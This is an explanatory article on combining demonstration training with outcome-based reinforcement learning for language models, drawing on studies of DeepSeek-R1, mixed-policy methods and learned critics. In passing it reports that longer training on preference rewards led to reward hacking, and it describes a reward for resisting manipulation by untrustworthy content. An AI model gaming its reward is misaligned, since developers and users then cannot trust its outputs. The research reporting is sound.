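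Reinforcement learning can still cause serious forgetting. The Minecraft agent needed a KL penalty that kept it close to the policy it had learned from videos. Without the penalty, its progress stalled after 100,000 games, and it never got beyond basics such as planks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think that while practicing the first steps, the agent forgot skills it would have needed later. RL's Razor describes a tendency in fairly small models over limited training, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody has established whether it holds in frontier models.

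### Learning one rule too well

Examples can also make a model rigid on the task they are meant to teach. In Chu and colleagues' card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, finding a route through city streets, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative directions such as "left". Each model started from the same short round of demonstrations, then received either more demonstrations or outcome training.

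| Test with a changed rule | Before further training | Outcome training | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. The score may have fallen from 80.8% to 1.3% because the model kept giving compass directions when the new rule required relative ones, rather than because it could no longer navigate. Chu and colleagues saw a similar problem in the card game, where a heavily trained model kept applying the old rule. Every demonstration had used the same rule, so the model could do well without using the instructions.

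The results were similar when the appearance changed. When the model trained on black cards, its score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with outcome training and fell to 13.7% with more demonstrations.

The paper's title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, is broader than this evidence. In the card game, the outcome-trained model could also revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. Training improved its score under the new rule by about 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only about half a point with one round, so much of the gain depended on the chance to try again. The sharp drop after further demonstrations is more convincing, but those demonstrations all used the same rule.

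A later paper, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), attributes the gap partly to the training data and tries to close it by filtering the examples. It also notes that small models trained on a stronger model's responses can reason better than models trained with reinforcement learning. So demonstrations don't have to lead to memorization, but a narrow set of them makes it more likely.

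Too many demonstrations at the start can also limit what later training can repair. Chu and colleagues applied outcome training to a model that had already overlearned the original card rule, and the model didn't recover its ability to follow the new one. It had needed the first demonstrations to give a readable answer, but further training on them eventually prevented it from adapting.

### Copying awkward language

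Models also learn flaws in the wording of demonstrations. Few human-written training responses exist in smaller languages, so developers often machine-translate English ones. Samuel and colleagues tested the effect in Norwegian Bokmål by making two versions of a model already trained on LIMA. One learned from machine-translated responses. The other generated its own responses to the translated prompts, and a judge model graded them for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness but not fluency.

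Five native speakers compared two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on its own responses won 67.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. About a third were ties, and when the speakers did have a preference, it was mostly because of occasional unnatural phrases in the other model's answers. A separate fluency score, which agreed well with the speakers' judgments, fell during training on translations. During reinforcement learning, it rose early and then stayed at about 93 out of 100.

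The judge, Mistral Nemo, wrote much less fluent Norwegian than the model it was grading. To see whether this mattered, the researchers tried eight judges with fluency scores from 39 to 84. The resulting models all scored between 92 and 94, and their fluency barely correlated with that of their judges. A judge that can read Norwegian can identify a helpful answer even if it can't write one that sounds natural.

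The model stayed fluent here although the reward didn't measure fluency. It had learned natural Norwegian in pretraining, nothing in the reward favoured worse phrasing, and a KL penalty kept it close to its starting point. The small models that switched from Korean or Ukrainian to English, however, earned more reward by switching. A behaviour that the checker doesn't measure may last if the model already has it and no conflicting behaviour earns reward more easily.

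The Norwegian experiment shows that even a small number of poor examples can have a lasting effect. When the researchers translated LIMA's 1,000 examples into Norwegian and used them before reinforcement learning, the final fluency score was 91.0, compared with 94.2 when they left the examples in English. The experiment doesn't show that a model's own responses are better than good human examples, because no suitable set of examples by native speakers was available for comparison.

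## How well do combinations of the two perform?

A model may need a few demonstrations before outcome training can work, but too many can leave it unable to adapt afterwards. Developers who use both kinds of training therefore have to decide how much of each to use and in what order. Researchers have tested four main combinations.

| Design | Whose text the model learns from | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
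| Demonstrations, then outcomes | Other people's or models' text, then its own | Tokens to copy, then pass/fail verdicts |
| Both in one stage | Both kinds at once | Both kinds at once |
| A reward learned from demonstrations | Its own | The verdict of a critic trained on the demonstrations |
| On-policy distillation | Its own | A teacher model's probabilities for each next token |

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

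DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on outcomes alone, was hard to read and weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on thousands of demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning. This short first round is called a cold start. R1-Zero wrote some of the examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).
2. It ran GRPO on reasoning problems, with the language-consistency reward added.
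3. It sampled solutions from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, to improve skills such as writing and role-play, and trained the original base model on the whole set.
4. It ran GRPO for another 1,700 steps. Reward models for helpfulness and safety contributed only in the last 400.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each training stage. AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond test reasoning, IFEval tests instruction-following, and the last two tests use a judge model to rate chat answers.

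| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The cold start accounts for about two-thirds of R1's lead over R1-Zero in instruction-following. But the model it produced was much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of demonstrations. Outcome training in stage 2 closed most of the gap on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, and hardly changed the score on IFEval, which measures instruction-following.

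After stage 3, the model matched R1-Zero on AIME even though it had learned only from demonstrations. It scored four points higher than the model that had written its reasoning examples, a difference of only about one AIME problem. These results show that demonstrations can pass on almost all the accuracy that another model gained from outcomes. Stage 3 also raised the score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing, from 25.6 to 44.8.

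Stage 4 produced the largest late gains, 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. Some of this may reflect the preferences of judge models, because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared using ArenaHard's prompt format. DeepSeek also found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only briefly.

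R1 never regained all of R1-Zero's reasoning scores. It stayed about four points behind on GPQA and scored 78.8 against R1-Zero's 88.1 on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition. The stages differ in data, rewards and length, so the table can't show whether a simpler sequence would have worked as well.

### Putting both in one stage

When the two kinds of training happen in separate stages, the model gets no help during outcome training with problems it always fails, even if someone has a worked solution. Several "mixed-policy" methods address this by adding demonstrations to outcome training.

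LUFFY adds a demonstration to the model's own rollouts in a GRPO group. If all the rollouts fail, the demonstration is the group's only success, and without it the model would learn nothing from that group.

A demonstration can contain tokens that the model considers very unlikely, and a simple version of this update would barely reinforce them. LUFFY therefore replaces a token's probability $\pi$ in the objective with

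$$f(\pi)=\frac{\pi}{\pi+\lambda}$$

The push on the token's log-probability is then proportional to $\lambda\pi/(\pi+\lambda)^2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the push is 0.083 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.090 for one with probability 0.9. Without the adjustment, the pushes would be 0.01 and 0.9, so training would mostly reinforce tokens that were already likely.

ReLIFT alternates between the two methods. It runs outcome training, trains on demonstrations for the problems the model can't solve, and then resumes outcome training.

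The papers that introduced such methods reported better results than training on demonstrations and then outcomes. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite. They used about 46,000 mathematics problems with demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, the same training set as the earlier papers. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves and took the results for three other methods from the original papers:

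- SRFT adds the demonstration loss and the outcome loss together in every batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and has it write the rest.
- HPT uses a demonstration if every rollout fails, and GRPO otherwise.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 52.2% | 33.9% |
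| Demonstrations, then outcomes | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| LUFFY | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 15.6% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 17.0% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 21.5% |

Limozin and colleagues trace most of the earlier papers' results to two bugs in widely used training software. To save memory, developers often split a batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up the pieces' gradients before updating the weights. One of the bugs made the DeepSpeed library use only the first piece's gradient when a certain memory-saving option was switched on.

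The second bug gave every piece the same weight regardless of its length. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter piece counts nine times as much. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of the demonstration-trained Qwen model from 48.3% to 54.0% on a slightly different set of tests. The first bug accounted for most of the difference.

The mixed methods ran on other software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug weakened only the baseline. SRFT's baseline instead suffered from a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers. Correcting the settings raised that baseline from 48.3% to 53.8%.

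Separate stages helped Llama most because it started with little mathematical skill. After training on demonstrations, it earned about 60% of the available reward when outcome training began. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never got above 30% in 500 steps. Most of its rollouts under these two methods failed, so it learned little from them, and demonstrations were too small a part of the training to make up for that.

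Extra computation from the added round of demonstrations doesn't explain the winning method's result. A shorter version with only 50 steps of outcome training reached 55.6% on Qwen with about half the computation of LUFFY and less than half that of ReLIFT.

The reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT used one random seed each, and LUFFY scored below its published average of 50.1%. But even that average is lower than the corrected result for demonstrations alone. On three tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT scored highest, with 62.5% against 59.9% for separate stages. The comparison didn't include a mixed method applied to a model that had already learned properly from demonstrations, so mixing might still help at that point.

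Outcome training also shortened Qwen's responses from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. That removed some of the wordiness it had copied from R1, but nobody tested whether people found the shorter reasoning easier to follow.

### How much do outcomes add?

Most studies report only the result of the whole sequence, which hides how much each stage contributed. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out to measure the second stage separately. They preregistered the main experiment, fixing their hypotheses, statistical tests and definition of a small effect before running it.

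The task was to find out why a neural network's training run had gone wrong. The model received the run's settings, performance summaries and log extracts. It had to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checked each part and gave partial credit, for a total score between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,200 perfect answers produced by the program that generated the tasks. Outcome training lasted only 60 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, so it covered at most 960 of the 1,200 training tasks. It used 7,680 rollouts, about one seven-hundredth of the number used for R1-Zero.

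| Training | Hard tasks | New variants of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then outcomes | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| Outcomes alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |

The preregistered tests covered the two most relevant groups of tasks. Outcome training after demonstrations raised scores by 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard tasks (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and by 0.33 points on the new variants (0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is statistically detectable but too small to matter much.

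The model still had about 17 points left to gain on the hard tasks, so it hadn't reached the maximum. Sagtani and Garg suggest that it kept making the same mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't fully solved, three attempts all received the same score. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores, even if each attempt earned partial credit.

This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it. The short training run or the low learning rate could also be the cause. In the April study, 50 steps of outcome training after demonstrations, at five times the learning rate, added 3.4 points. The full 500 steps added 4.8 points for Qwen and 9.8 for Llama.

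Perfect demonstrations also gave the first stage an advantage. If a developer had only a few rough examples, outcome training would have more left to improve. The November result is a good reason to compare a finished model with its demonstration-trained version as well as with the base model, but it doesn't show that outcome training generally adds little.

### Choosing varied demonstrations

If the first stage determines which attempts the model can make in the second, the choice of demonstrations should matter even when all of them are correct. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* tests this by selecting different demonstrations from the same pool.

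A program labels the steps in each solution, such as splitting a problem into cases or making a move in a puzzle. It then describes the solution by how often each kind of step occurs, where it occurs and what follows it. To build a diverse set, the program groups similar solutions, then repeatedly picks the one least like those it has already chosen from the group. To build a set of similar solutions of the same size, it picks solutions whose descriptions are close together. Each set is then used in the same demonstration and outcome training.

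On generated puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on the diverse set solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved. Its pass@8 was 16.9 percentage points higher on kinds of puzzle that appeared in outcome training but not in the demonstrations.

The study also varied the number of teacher models while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. With twelve teachers instead of one, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@64 was about 18 points higher on a separate set of puzzles. This supports the advice to use more teachers, which came from the Olmo 3 comparison of training stages.

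Using more teachers can bring in better teachers as well as more variety. In another experiment, a single model wrote every candidate solution. A diverse selection of these solutions still beat a selection of similar ones by 3.4 to 6.2 points of pass@8, averaged over ten mathematics tests, so variety seems to help by itself.

One likely reason is that varied demonstrations give GRPO more groups to learn from. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both passes and failures is

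$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of containing both passes and failures when $p=0.5$, and no chance when $p$ is 0 or 1. Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many groups they learn from.

The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. Before outcome training, the model trained on diverse demonstrations had mixed results on 35 of 64 problems, compared with 30 for the model trained on similar demonstrations and 33 for the model trained on neither set.

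Some of the variety from diverse demonstrations lasted through outcome training. Correct answers from two Qwen3 models varied 15% and 17% more in wording, on the study's measure, when the models had first trained on diverse demonstrations. But a difference in wording doesn't reliably show a difference in method, and the comparison doesn't show how much variety outcome training removed.

The comparison with deliberately similar demonstrations also overstates what a developer could expect to gain. The method improved average scores by a relative 1.2% to 10.8% over random selection and four other ways of choosing demonstrations. However, it needs little compute, taking three hours to select from about 2.1 million solutions on one machine without a graphics processor.

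### Learning a reward from demonstrations

For tasks such as writing poetry, there may be plenty of good examples but no program that can check the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the examples to train a critic, which then takes the place of the verifier. The method, called RARO, repeats these steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
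2. The critic sees that answer next to an expert's, without being told which is which. It picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the model earns one for fooling the critic. Both can also earn a smaller reward for a tie.

One network plays both roles. The model's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the critic picks the model's answer}\\ \tau & \text{if the critic declares a tie}\\ 0 & \text{if the critic picks the expert's answer}\end{cases}$$

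Ties become important as the model improves. Once the two answers are equally good, a critic that had to choose would be guessing, and the model's rewards would be random. In one setting the researchers tried, the critic's reward for a tie was 0.55, so it should choose an answer only when it is more than 55% sure.

The researchers compared RARO with training on demonstrations and, where a verifier existed, with training on outcomes. Countdown is the number puzzle with a fixed target of 24, and DeepMath is a collection of math problems. For poetry, GPT-5 judged how often the model's poem beat the expert's.

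| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Demonstrations | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Outcomes | 57.7% | 66.2% | No verifier |

On Countdown, RARO performed nearly as well as training with a real verifier, and the model learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack. On DeepMath, RARO remained almost nine points behind training with a verifier. Judging an answer there can be as hard as solving the problem, so a learned critic is a poorer substitute for a verifier.

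The demonstrations in this comparison contained answers but no separate reasoning. A model trained on full teacher traces, as in the April study, would probably have performed better. RARO's critic doesn't receive the reasoning either, so it doesn't directly affect whether the chain of thought is readable. But it compares the whole final answer with an expert's, so it can reward qualities that a pass/fail check doesn't measure.

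*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic on the reasoning itself. The method, R-AIRL, uses expert reasoning as good examples, along with any of the model's own reasoning that ends in the expert's answer. The bad examples are attempts that end in a different answer and expert solutions with errors deliberately added. The added errors keep the critic from relying on expert style alone to recognize good reasoning.

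The method needs no separate verifier, but it compares the model's final answers with the expert's, much as an ordinary verifier does on a problem with one correct answer. An attempt that reaches the right answer by faulty steps therefore still counts as good.

R-AIRL beat demonstration training in seven of nine combinations of model and test, counting the best of its three versions in each. On GSM8K, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with demonstration training. Choosing the best version each time makes the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

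The critic could score either the end of the reasoning only or every token. Scoring only the end worked best in seven of the nine cases. In the GSM8K example, accuracy was only 38.4% when the critic scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues found this most detailed feedback harder to train with, although it should be the most useful for finding a faulty step.

### A teacher for the student's own attempts

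On-policy distillation gives detailed feedback without training a critic. The student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in that attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose a student solving the cookie problem writes "4 + 2 = 6", which a pass/fail reward would reinforce. In a simple form of on-policy distillation, each token instead gets an advantage of

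$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the advantage is −3.4. This trains the student to make that step less often, even though the answer was right. The student gets this feedback on its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstration training doesn't provide.

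*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current recipe that uses this method to combine specialists, each trained on demonstrations and then with GRPO. The student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary because comparing only the token the student wrote was often unstable. This stage replaces the mixed round of reinforcement learning in the company's previous recipe.

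The best possible student has the same probabilities as its teacher, so the objective settles choices of method and wording that a pass/fail reward leaves open. But it only weakly discourages a loss of variety. Suppose a teacher uses the dozens, direct and per-batch methods 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A student that always uses the dozens method has a loss of just 0.51. The same student's demonstration loss would be infinite, because it never uses the other two methods. The specialists were also trained on outcomes, so they may have less variety to pass on.

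The specialists' rewards depend on the task. Programs check work that has clear answers. For other tasks, DeepSeek uses rubrics (written lists of criteria), and the model being trained also judges the work. Reinforcement learning trains the model to do the tasks and to judge them at the same time. *Kimi K2* (2025) had already combined verifiable rewards with a rubric that the model applied to its own outputs.

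DeepSeek's account of this training doesn't name a separate reward for style or clarity. It also doesn't list the rubrics' criteria, so readers can't tell whether they include clarity or how much it counts. DeepSeek does describe length penalties, which it varies to produce specialists that reason for longer or shorter. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty changed a model's grammar, so these penalties could affect how the reasoning reads.

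*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts a stage of on-policy distillation between training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The developers first train the smaller Glimmer model for about one pass on each set of demonstrations, so that it doesn't become too certain of particular responses. They then train it on its own attempts, with the larger Muse Spark as the teacher. They found that this middle stage consistently improved the results of later reinforcement learning, but their description of it doesn't include the size of the improvement.

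Some rewards in Glimmer's final stage depend on what the model writes as well as whether it succeeds. For example, the model earns a reward for completing a task while noting in its chain of thought that some of the content it read is untrustworthy. This reward is meant to help the model resist manipulation, but it could also make the model's reasoning more informative to a reader.

### Repairs with and without evidence

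Accuracy was the main result in most of these experiments. The table matches the combinations with the losses that outcome training can cause or fail to repair. It also includes results from the earlier experiments on expert traces.

| Loss | Evidence of a repair | Not measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer ways to solve a problem | Diverse demonstrations, then outcomes: more problems solved in several attempts and more varied wording than with similar demonstrations | R1's stage scores; the main comparisons of mixed methods, RARO and R-AIRL |
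| Mixed languages in the reasoning | R1's language reward, alongside readable demonstrations | The April and November studies; RARO and R-AIRL |
| Reasoning that doesn't explain the answer | A few clear expert traces, then outcomes | R1's stage scores; the April and November studies; RARO |
| Weak instruction-following and chat | R1's cold start, second round of demonstrations and preference rewards | The April and November studies |
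| Prose that people find hard to read | None | All of these comparisons |

R1's chat scores and RARO's poem comparisons come closest to measuring prose, but models judged both. GPT-5 judged the poems on literary quality and on how closely they followed the request, so a poem could win without being easier to read. Timing contractors as they check solutions, as Kirchner and colleagues did, would be a more direct test, because the contractors have to follow a solution well enough to decide whether it is correct.
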